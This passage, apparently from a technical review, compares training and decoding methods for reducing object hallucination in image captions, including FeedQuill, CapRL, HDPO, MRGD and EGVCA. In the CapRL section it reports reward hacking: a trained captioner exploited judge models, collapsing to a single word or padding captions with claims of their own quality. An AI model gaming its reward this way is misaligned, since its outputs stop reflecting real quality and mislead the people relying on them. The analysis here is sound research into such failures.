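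The reward checks added detail against COCO's annotations, so it covers only 80 kinds of object. Captions shrank from 110 to 81 tokens, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mainly to the loss of redundant or invented content. The recall results support this explanation for COCO objects, but the captions could have lost other details without affecting the reward. Long and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with COCO labels hardly raised its coverage of a longer list of objects.

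The reward also doesn't depend on what the caption says about each object. For one photograph, the original model described a pair of zebras fighting in the grass. The trained model described several zebras, some standing on top of each other and others running around. Both captions name the same COCO object, so the reward can't favour the more accurate one.

Because most images have no human annotations, the paper also tests rewards based on an object detector, keeping only detections with a confidence above 0.7. CHAIRi rose from 6.8 to 7.8 percent, and CHAIRs from 17.8 to between 22 and 26 percent, depending on the detector. The paper doesn't report recall for these versions. Recall matters most here because, as with CHAIR-DPO, the reward counts a real object as an error if the detector misses it.

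### FeedQuill and units of information

Checking the colours, actions and positions in a caption requires a finer measure than a list of objects. In *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits each caption into the smallest statements that make sense alone, such as "the woman wears a coat" and "the coat is red". The paper uses these statements both to evaluate captions, in a benchmark called DeCapBench, and to train models, with a method called FeedQuill.

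DeCapBench has 400 images with very detailed human descriptions, which experts split into units in the same way. GPT-4o looks at each image and checks every unit of the model's caption. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the units in the caption, $\mathcal{T}$ the correct ones, $\mathcal{O}$ the units in the human description, and $\mathcal{Q}$ the units that appear in both texts. Precision and recall are then

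$$s_p=\frac{|\mathcal{T}|}{|\mathcal{P}|}\qquad s_r=\frac{|\mathcal{Q}|+|\mathcal{T}\setminus\mathcal{Q}|}{|\mathcal{O}|+|\mathcal{T}\setminus\mathcal{Q}|}$$

The set $\mathcal{T}\setminus\mathcal{Q}$ contains correct details that the human description lacks. Suppose a caption has 12 units and 10 are correct. Of those 10, 7 also appear in a human description with 20 units, and the other 3 belong to $\mathcal{T}\setminus\mathcal{Q}$. Precision is 10/12, or 83 percent. Recall is (7+3)/(20+3), or 43 percent, and F1 is 0.57. The final score averages this F1 with a second F1 that excludes units that don't directly describe the image, such as remarks about its mood.

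Correct details that the annotators missed deserve credit, but crediting them also rewards padding. If the caption in the example adds ten true but trivial statements, such as "the pavement is on the ground", recall rises to 61 percent and F1 to 0.73. *BalCapRL* (2026) addresses this in its own reward by also checking whether a statement refers to something a person could point to in the image.

Even so, the score matches human ratings more closely than earlier measures do. On 500 captions, its correlation with human ratings was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the best of the 13 other measures tested.

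FeedQuill builds its training signal in four steps:

1. The model writes several captions for the same image, and a language model splits them into units.
2. Several open vision-language models judge whether each unit is correct.
3. One set of preference pairs favours the caption with the larger share of correct units. Another favours the caption with more units, whether or not they are correct.
4. A separate reward model learns from each set. PPO then trains the captioning model on the sum of the two rewards, with half weight on the number of units.

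This is a weighted sum with an unusual coverage term, because an invented detail raises it as much as a real one. Only the correctness term discourages invention. Ye and colleagues tested each term alone on LLaVA-1.5, and these are the resulting DeCapBench scores in percent:

| Reward | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Correctness only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of units only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
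| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Neither term works well alone. Using only correctness adds less than a point, probably because captions gain precision but not coverage, and using only the number of units more than halves the 7B model's score. A simple fix is to count only verified units. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) does this when it runs FeedQuill for comparison, using the F1 of the verified units as the reward.

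The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, but coverage appears to have risen, judging by the combined score. Even if every unit were correct, a score of 34.5 percent would require a recall of about $0.345/(2-0.345)$, or 21 percent. The base model, which scored 24.5 percent, could have had that much recall only if fewer than about 30 percent of its units were correct, which seems very unlikely. This calculation is approximate because it treats the score as a single F1.

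Hallucination on COCO also fell sharply. For the 7B model, CHAIRi dropped from 25.3 to 2.6 percent and CHAIRs from 47.8 to 5.1 percent. These figures are reported without object recall or caption length, and they are hard to compare with other results. The base model's CHAIRi is far above the 14.4 percent in Lee's tests, and the POVID scores are identical to those in its original paper, so the table may mix different test settings. Fewer errors on COCO and more detail on DeCapBench are encouraging together, but they don't compare the models at equal coverage.

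The judge models that check the units may also accept guesses if they share the captioning model's biases, such as a tendency to report a fork beside a knife. An invented fork could then raise both parts of the reward. Combining several judges reduces this risk only if they make different mistakes. Using GPT-4o for the final test adds a partly independent check.

FeedQuill also raised the DeCapBench score of a stronger model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 43.5 to 55.7 percent, just above GPT-4o's 53.4. That lead is less impressive because FeedQuill's training signal closely resembles the benchmark. Most of the model's scores on general benchmarks stayed level, but its MME perception score fell from 1580 to 1515.

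### CapRL and captions that answer questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a caption for being useful to someone who can't see the image. It measures usefulness by having a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, read the caption and answer multiple-choice questions about the image. If the model answers three of four questions correctly, the reward is 0.75.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes five questions for each image. A smaller vision-language model then answers them with and without the image. The filter keeps only the questions that this model usually gets right with the image and wrong without it, which removes questions that give away their own answers. About 75,000 images remained after filtering.

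Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares captions of the same image instead of predicting their rewards. If the model writes $G$ captions with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the training signal for caption $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes captions that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. As in the object-F1 method, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

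Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way and tested it in a similar setting called Prism, where a text-only model answers benchmark questions from captions. Average accuracy over 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9 to 48.3 percent, the same as with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The largest gains were on charts and infographics, but accuracy on MMStar also rose, from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. Using just one question per image gave most of the improvement.

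They also tried having a vision-language model rate captions directly, but the model being trained easily exploited the ratings. One judge gave short captions higher scores, and the trained model's output eventually collapsed to the single word ":description". Another gave long captions higher scores, and the output filled up with irrelevant text, including repeated claims that the captions were high quality. Average accuracy was 38.4 percent with the first judge and 42.5 percent with the second, well below CapRL's 48.3 percent.

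CapRL checks a detail only if a question depends on it. Take the photograph of the woman in the red coat, and suppose three questions ask about the colour of her coat, the animal she is walking and the vehicle parked nearby, each with four options. These are the expected rewards if the text-only model guesses at random when the caption doesn't help:

| Caption | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Red coat, dog, bicycle | 1.00 |
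| Red coat, dog, bicycle and an invented bench | 1.00 |
| Red coat, dog | 0.75 |
| Blue coat, dog, bicycle | 0.67 |

The reward penalises the missing bicycle and the wrong colour, but not the bench. It also encourages guessing. If the captioning model leaves out a colour it is unsure of, the text-only model has a 25 percent chance of answering correctly, so stating any colour more than 25 percent likely to be right raises the expected reward.

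Padding works similarly, since each added detail might answer a question. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a length term to discourage padding. The term starts to fall only after 2,048 tokens and reaches zero at 3,072, so it stops extreme padding but doesn't affect an image caption of a few hundred words.

CapRL therefore gives good evidence of more usable detail but no direct evidence of less hallucination, since its results include no hallucination rate. Another experiment suggests that the captions are at least accurate enough to be useful. The researchers used CapRL's model to write new captions for the images in ShareGPT4V, an existing caption collection, and trained other models on the new captions. Those models averaged 58.7 percent over 12 benchmarks, against 56.7 percent for models trained on the original captions. More detail could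 produce that gain even if the number of errors also rose. *CCCaption* (2026) lists severe hallucinations and excessive length among the problems of reinforcement learning for captions, and rewards correctness separately from completeness.

### HDPO and captions that go wrong late

Preference pairs can also preserve detail without an explicit coverage reward. DPA, a phrase-level method, forms pairs by replacing one phrase with another. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents HDPO, which uses captions that share a long opening and differ at the end.

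The preferred caption in these pairs is a detailed ShareGPT4V caption of more than 300 tokens. To make the rejected caption, a program removes the last two sentences of the preferred one, adds a phrase such as "In addition" or "Moreover", and has LLaVA-1.5-7B continue. It repeats the continuation step three times, which keeps the two captions at roughly the same length. The shared opening mostly cancels out in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on the endings, where errors are most common. Unlike selective EOS supervision, this method doesn't directly encourage the model to stop earlier.

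HDPO combines about 6,000 of these pairs with two other kinds:

- About 10,000 pairs target weak use of the image. The model writes the rejected caption after losing the parts of the image to which it pays most attention. GPT-4o-mini shortens long preferred captions to match the rejected ones.
- About 6,000 pairs target misleading prompts. The prompt begins with a false description of the image, and the rejected caption repeats its errors.

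The ablation trains LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding one kind of pair at a time. All scores are percentages, and the last column is the F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions.

| Pairs used in training | CHAIRs (COCO) | CHAIRi (COCO) | CHAIR (AMBER) | Yes/no F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 14.2 | 7.6 | 74.5 |
| Misleading prompts | 51.2 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 78.1 |
| + Late errors | 28.4 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 78.9 |
| + Weak use of the image | 16.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 84.1 |

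Adding the late-error pairs halved CHAIRi, but it also doubled the training data. Fu and colleagues found that HDPO improves with more data in the same mix, so part of the reduction may come from the larger dataset.

Another test used prompts for 800-word descriptions. AMBER CHAIR was 9.0 percent for the base model, 3.4 percent for full HDPO, and 4.6 percent for HDPO without the late-error pairs. The late-error pairs therefore help with long descriptions, but the other pairs alone achieve most of the reduction.

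Training on all three kinds of pair reduced Cover on AMBER only from 51.8 to 50.2 percent and length from 75 to 69 words. Based on Lee's stopping curve, stopping LLaVA-1.5-7B early enough to match that Cover would give a CHAIR of roughly 6.7 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for HDPO. Early stopping would therefore reproduce only about a fifth of HDPO's reduction in CHAIR, similar to the share for RLAIF-V on AMBER. But RLAIF-V also lost 12 points of recall on COCO, and the HDPO paper doesn't report recall there. It also doesn't report Cover for the ablations, so it's unclear which kinds of pair preserved the detail.

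Fu and colleagues instead emphasise Cover divided by length, which rises from 0.69 to 0.73. This ratio can improve even when a model loses detail. For example, CSR scores 0.70, slightly better than the base model, although its Cover is almost 7 points lower.

The paper acknowledges that nobody checks whether the rejected endings are wrong. If LLaVA's ending is true, training makes a correct detail less likely. The preferred endings can also lack detail. In the paper's example, the preferred description of a kitchen ends by remarking that the arrangement is neat, while the rejected one ends with a table and some chairs. The chairs may be invented, but the pair also favours a general remark over named objects. DPO has no judge scoring outputs during training for the model to exploit, but the model can still learn to prefer general remarks from pairs like this.

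BPO, one of the paper's comparison methods, increased coverage rather than just preserving it. BPO makes rejected captions by adding noise to the image or by having the model's language component insert errors. On AMBER, it raised Cover from 51.8 to 58.8 percent and lowered CHAIR from 7.6 to 5.0 percent, with descriptions about twice as long. Hal fell only slightly, from 35.1 to 33.5 percent, as expected if each description names more objects and each object is less likely to be wrong. Repeated mentions of real objects may explain some of the drop in CHAIR, but not the higher Cover.

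## Controlling detail while the description is generated

Training sets one balance between errors and omissions for everyone who uses a model, but several methods let a user or developer adjust it afterwards. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suggest that someone with a visual impairment may want as few false claims as possible, while a developer generating captions to train other models may accept some errors to get more detail. One blind or low-vision user quoted by Huh and colleagues, though, asked for as much detail as possible.

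### Prompts and the EOS bias

The simplest control is the prompt. Asking for a brief description instead of a detailed one changes which words the model writes, and in Lee's tests it reduced hallucination slightly more than early stopping did at the same coverage. But prompts are coarse, and similar requests can affect models differently. When Mañas and colleagues asked for the properties they wanted in a caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi on COCO fell from 15.1 to 13.5 percent and its recall from 81.3 to 80.4 percent. With Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a newer model, captions grew from 92 to 160 words, CHAIRi rose from 5.8 to 6.1 percent, and recall hardly changed.

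The EOS bias changes only where a caption ends, but a developer with access to the token scores can adjust it finely. Ending captions slightly earlier gives the largest reduction in hallucination per point of recall lost. On Lee's held-out COCO images, giving up the first point of LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall lowers its distinct-object hallucination rate by about 2 points, from 26.9 to 24.7 percent. Each further point of recall lost lowers the rate by only about 1 point.

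A negative bias does little to restore detail in RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, which mostly repeat themselves when they write more.

### Choosing between candidate sentences

Multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), the method of Mañas and colleagues, can both add and remove detail. It builds a caption one sentence at a time:

1. The vision-language model samples several candidates for the next sentence, 30 in the main experiments.
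2. Two scoring programs, called reward models, rate the caption so far with each candidate attached.
3. The software keeps the candidate with the highest combined score and repeats the process until the caption ends.

The combined score is

$$s=w\,r_{\text{hal}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is higher for captions with fewer hallucinations, $r_{\text{rec}}$ estimates object recall, and the user sets $w$ between 0 and 1. Suppose one candidate adds only a bicycle, giving an $r_{\text{hal}}$ of 0.9 and an $r_{\text{rec}}$ of 0.4. Another adds a bicycle, a car and a doubtful bench, giving 0.6 on both. The cautious sentence wins if $w$ is above 0.4, and the fuller one wins below that.

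The hallucination reward comes from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, trained on existing preference pairs that include those of RLHF-V and POVID. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{hal}}(y_w)-r_{\text{hal}}(y_l)\big)+\big(r_{\text{hal}}(y_w)-1\big)^2+r_{\text{hal}}(y_l)^2$$

The first term has the same logistic form as DPO. The other two push the scores towards 1 and 0, so the scores are on roughly the same scale as recall. This reward model is trained on preference pairs, so it could also learn to favour sparse captions, but the recall reward can offset that during generation.

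The recall reward needs no training. An object detector lists the objects in the image, and a program counts the nouns in the caption that are close in meaning to a listed object, then divides by the length of the list. The estimate is rough because, on COCO, the detector finds only 56 percent of the annotated objects, and 37 percent of its detections are wrong. The formula also counts matching nouns instead of matched objects, so calling the same person "man" and "pedestrian" could earn credit twice.

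These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent:

| Setting | CHAIRi (COCO) | Recall (COCO) | CHAIR (AMBER) | Cover (AMBER) | Hal (AMBER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| $w=1$ | 4.5 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 52.4 | 15.9 |
| $w=0.75$ | 4.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 56.7 | 17.3 |
| $w=0.5$ | 5.3 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| $w=0.25$ | 7.7 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 63.8 | 37.7 |
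| $w=0$ | 24.2 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

With $w$ at 0.25, MRGD halves CHAIRi on COCO without losing any recall, so ending descriptions early can't explain the improvement. On AMBER, the same setting raises Cover by 14.5 points and lowers CHAIR, but Hal gets worse because the descriptions name more objects. Even at $w=1$, recall on COCO falls by only 5 points, compared with 12 for RLAIF-V in Lee's tests, although RLAIF-V's CHAIRi was somewhat lower.

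The right value of $w$ depends on the images. The detector found an average of 21.4 objects per image in COCO and 9.9 in AMBER, which makes the recall reward lower on COCO. LLaVA-1.5-7B needs a $w$ of about 0.25 to keep its recall on COCO, while even $w=1$ preserves coverage on AMBER.

MRGD also works on newer models without retraining the reward models, but the gains are smaller. With $w$ at 0.5, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's CHAIRi on COCO falls from 5.8 to 4.8 percent at the same recall, and its Cover on AMBER rises from 66.0 to 68.9 percent. Llama had already gone through DPO with examples about visual accuracy, so it had fewer errors to remove. The results for the 2.2-billion-parameter SmolVLM-2 are similar.

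The setting can change a caption's wording as well as the number of objects it mentions, as in one published example with a photograph of an otter near two frisbees. The caption from greedy decoding described the animal as a brown bear. At $w=1$, the caption correctly named the otter but described the frisbees as "circular objects". At $w=0.5$, it named the frisbees but described the animal as "possibly a beaver". At $w=0$, it named both the otter and the frisbees but added a boat that wasn't there. CHAIR and recall measure only some of these differences.

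The main drawback is computing time. On an A100 GPU, a caption took 1.4 seconds with greedy decoding, 6.8 seconds with 10 candidates per sentence and 14.8 seconds with 30. Going from 10 to 30 candidates lowered CHAIRi only from 5.8 to 4.5 percent, so 10 may be enough for many uses. Selecting sentence by sentence is much more efficient than choosing between complete captions, since five candidates per sentence gave a lower hallucination rate than the best of 30 full captions.

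### Training a control for doubtful objects

A cheaper approach is to build the control into the model. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, present a method originally called HallE-Switch, which adds one small linear layer to a frozen LLaVA model. Let $e$ be the vector from which the model computes its scores for the next token. The layer, $W$, changes it to

$$e'=e+\varepsilon We$$

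and the user sets $\varepsilon$ between −1 and +1. At −1 the model should describe only objects that the vision encoder can make out, and at +1 it may add objects that it infers.

To teach the layer this difference, Zhai and colleagues ran a detector on COCO images and divided the annotated objects into those it found and those it missed. In training, they paired $\varepsilon=-1$ with captions GPT-4 wrote using only the detected objects, and $\varepsilon=+1$ with LLaVA's original training captions, which mention both detected and missed objects. The detector stands in for LLaVA's vision encoder, so the split won't always match which objects LLaVA can recognize.

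They tested the method on 100 images from Visual Genome, using GPT-4 to compare the objects in each caption with the annotations. All figures are percentages.

| Control value | CHAIRi (7B) | Coverage (7B) | CHAIRi (13B) | Coverage (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.3 | 33.6 | 16.0 | 33.4 |
| +1 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 14.6 | 36.1 |
| +0.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 32.3 |
| −0.5 | 24.9 | 35.9 | 13.8 | 33.1 |
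| −1 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 6.4 | 34.4 |

At −1, both models make fewer errors with no loss of coverage, and their captions are about 25 words longer than the original models'. The intermediate settings have little effect, and most of the improvement comes between −0.5 and −1.

The paper's main result, a 44 percent reduction in hallucination, comes from a different experiment. Zhai and colleagues put square brackets around the undetected objects in LLaVA's training captions and fine-tuned the 7B model on those captions. The model learned to bracket low-confidence objects. Of the objects it bracketed, 63.9 percent were wrong, compared with 17.1 percent of the others.

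The reported CHAIRi for all objects together is 14.0 percent, lower than the rate for either group, which is possible only because the paper changes the definition of CHAIR here. The numbers fit a rule that includes bracketed objects in the total but doesn't count their errors. With those errors counted, the rate would be about 26 percent, close to the original model's 25.3. The 13B model in the table also learned from bracketed captions, so its 6.4 percent may be low partly because of the same rule. The 7B model did not, so its drop from 25.3 to 20.9 percent is the more reliable result.

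The brackets are still useful because they reliably mark doubtful objects. A reader who sees "a street with a car and a [traffic light]" knows that the traffic light may not be there, so it can still be included in the caption.

### Restoring objects from the base model's caption

When training has already made a model leave objects out, the base model's caption may still contain them. Lee's restoration method uses this in four steps:

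1. Both the base model and the trained model describe the image.
2. A program lists the object categories that only the base model's caption names.
3. It looks up the probability that the base model gave to the first token of each of these objects when it first mentioned them.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the program adds "There is also a handbag in the image." (or whatever the object is) to the trained model's caption.

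Lee chose a threshold for each model on the first COCO set so that the restored captions matched the base model's recall, then applied it unchanged to the held-out set. These are the held-out results, in percent except for the number of added objects:

| Model | Recall | Distinct-object hallucination rate | Objects added (500 images) | Added objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1 | 26.9 | | |
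| RLAIF-V | 66.4 → 79.2 | 8.4 → 21.6 | 444 | 55 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6 → 79.5 | 7.6 → 25.0 | 565 | 59 |
| CSR | 64.7 → 79.7 | 12.2 → 25.8 | 527 | 55 |
| HA-DPO | 76.3 → 79.5 | 20.9 → 23.9 | 125 | 60 |

Recall returns almost to the base model's level, but most of the reduction in hallucination disappears. More than half of the added objects are wrong. The restored captions still have a lower error rate than the base model's because the trained models' own captions contain so few errors.

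The added objects are unreliable partly because the thresholds are low. They correspond to probabilities of only 28 percent for RLAIF-V, 18 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 20 percent for CSR, although Lee describes the method as adding high-confidence objects. Stricter thresholds would not have recovered enough recall. In the photograph where RLAIF-V had failed to mention a truck, restoration added the truck (44 percent), but also a car (31 percent) and a fire hydrant (29 percent) that the base model had invented. The invented traffic light, at 26 percent, fell just below the threshold.

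The probabilities do carry some information. Adding candidates at random instead, until recall was about the same, raised hallucination rates by 3.8 points for RLAIF-V and 1.6 points for CHAIR-DPO and CSR. Adding every candidate made all the models worse than the base model.

A developer who wants nearly full recall could also use the base model and stop it slightly early. Lee compared this option with restoration at equal recall. Near the base model's recall, restoration's hallucination rate was 3.1 points lower for RLAIF-V (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.2). It was 0.2 points lower for CHAIR-DPO and 0.3 points higher for CSR, so restoration gave these two models no measurable advantage over early stopping.

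Restoring only about half of the lost recall, with thresholds between 56 and 61 percent, increases the advantage over early stopping to 5.4 points for RLAIF-V (2.7 to 8.1) and 4.4 points for CHAIR-DPO (2.1 to 6.9). CSR's advantage of 1.9 points is uncertain (−0.3 to 4.5). RLAIF-V then has a recall of 72.3 percent and a hallucination rate of 12.1 percent, which is probably a better compromise than full restoration for most purposes.

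Lee set the thresholds and the criterion for success before generating the held-out captions, but added the comparison with early stopping afterwards. Restoration requires running two models, and its fixed sentences present doubtful objects as certain. "There may also be a handbag" would be a fairer way to describe an object that is more likely absent than present.

### Checking claims before keeping them

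Restoration doesn't separately check its candidates against the image. Other methods do check claims, but mainly to remove content. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LURE, which rewrites a finished caption. LURE builds on the paper's finding that a model is more likely to hallucinate objects that it is unsure of or mentions late in the caption.

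Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, check each sentence by asking how much the image contributes to it. Their method, EGVCA, computes the probability of the sentence twice, once with the image $v$ and once with a blank input $v_0$. For a sentence $c$ with tokens $c_1,c_2,\dots$, its evidence score is

$$E(c)=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_j\big[\log p(c_j\mid v,h,c_{<j})-\log p(c_j\mid v_0,h,c_{<j})\big]$$

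where $h$ is the prompt and the preceding sentences. EGVCA always keeps the first sentence. It then cuts the caption at the first sentence whose score is below a threshold, 0.25 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For a ten-token sentence, this means the image has to make the sentence at least 12 times more likely.

Averaging over a sentence can hide an invented object. Suppose the image adds 3 to the log-probability of "dog" and 3 to that of "bicycle", subtracts 1 from that of "bench", and doesn't affect the other 17 tokens. The average is 0.25, so the sentence passes even though the bench is invented. When a sentence fails, EGVCA discards it and every sentence after it, including the true ones.

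On COCO, EGVCA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 21.9 to 10.9 percent and its CHAIRi from 7.1 to 5.8 percent. Four scores that compare captions with human-written ones also improved, and Han and colleagues conclude from this that EGVCA doesn't harm caption quality. But COCO's human captions are single sentences, so these scores measure detail poorly. With the threshold at 1.0, CHAIRs fell to 6.5 percent, and SPICE, one of the four scores, was 21.3, almost the same as the 21.4 for uncut captions.

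EGVCA's main results don't include object recall, and a much simpler rule, keeping only the first sentence or two, might do as well. In the uncut captions, 4.1 percent of object mentions in the first sentence were wrong, 6.8 percent in the second, 9.7 percent in the third and 17.9 percent after that. Keeping only the first sentence would therefore give a CHAIRi of 4.1 percent, slightly better than EGVCA's 4.2 percent at its strictest threshold. Keeping the first two would give between 4.1 and 6.8 percent, and EGVCA's main result falls in that range. Comparing EGVCA with the stopping curve would show whether its image check gives better stopping points.

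*Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) checks individual objects instead. It asks the model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase, and uses the probability of the object's name as a measure of confidence. The preceding caption can't influence this answer. For a random pair of one real and one invented object from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, this check ranks the real one higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the object's probability within the caption.

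Two methods use the check. Best-of-N generates 10 captions and keeps the one with the highest average confidence. Filter-then-aggregate generates three captions, deletes every sentence that contains an object with a confidence of 1 percent or less, and has the model combine the remaining sentences. The cutoff is low because the probability is spread over everything the model could name.

Both methods greatly reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, lowering CHAIRi from 15.4 percent to 7.3 percent with best-of-N and 5.3 percent with filter-then-aggregate. Recall also falls in Liu and colleagues' own results, which contradicts their claim that the methods do not sacrifice the richness of the descriptions. Choosing the best of 10 captions instead of sampling one lowers recall from 77.1 to 70.4 percent. When three captions are combined, adding the filter lowers recall from 77.8 to 66.7 percent,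 although the final captions are longer than the original model's.

Early stopping probably can't account for the whole gain. On Lee's stopping curve, a similar 10-point loss in recall lowers CHAIRi only to about 8.5 percent. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and their base models started from different scores.

The results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, are less favourable. Filter-then-aggregate lowers CHAIRi from 9.9 to 3.1 percent, but F1 also falls, from 74.4 to 70.6 percent, so recall must have dropped considerably. Best-of-N reduces F1 less, to 72.7 percent, with a CHAIRi of 4.1 percent. The standard version of both methods looks for objects using the word list from CHAIR, which gives it an advantage on this test. Letting the model find the objects itself worked less well.

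The one-word check might be more useful for adding objects than for removing them. Lee's restoration ranks its candidates by their probability within the base caption, the measure that did worse in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Replacing that measure with the one-word check would take one extra query per image and might keep out some of the nonexistent cars and fire hydrants. The check may do worse on these candidates than on objects in general, though, because the trained model had already left them out.
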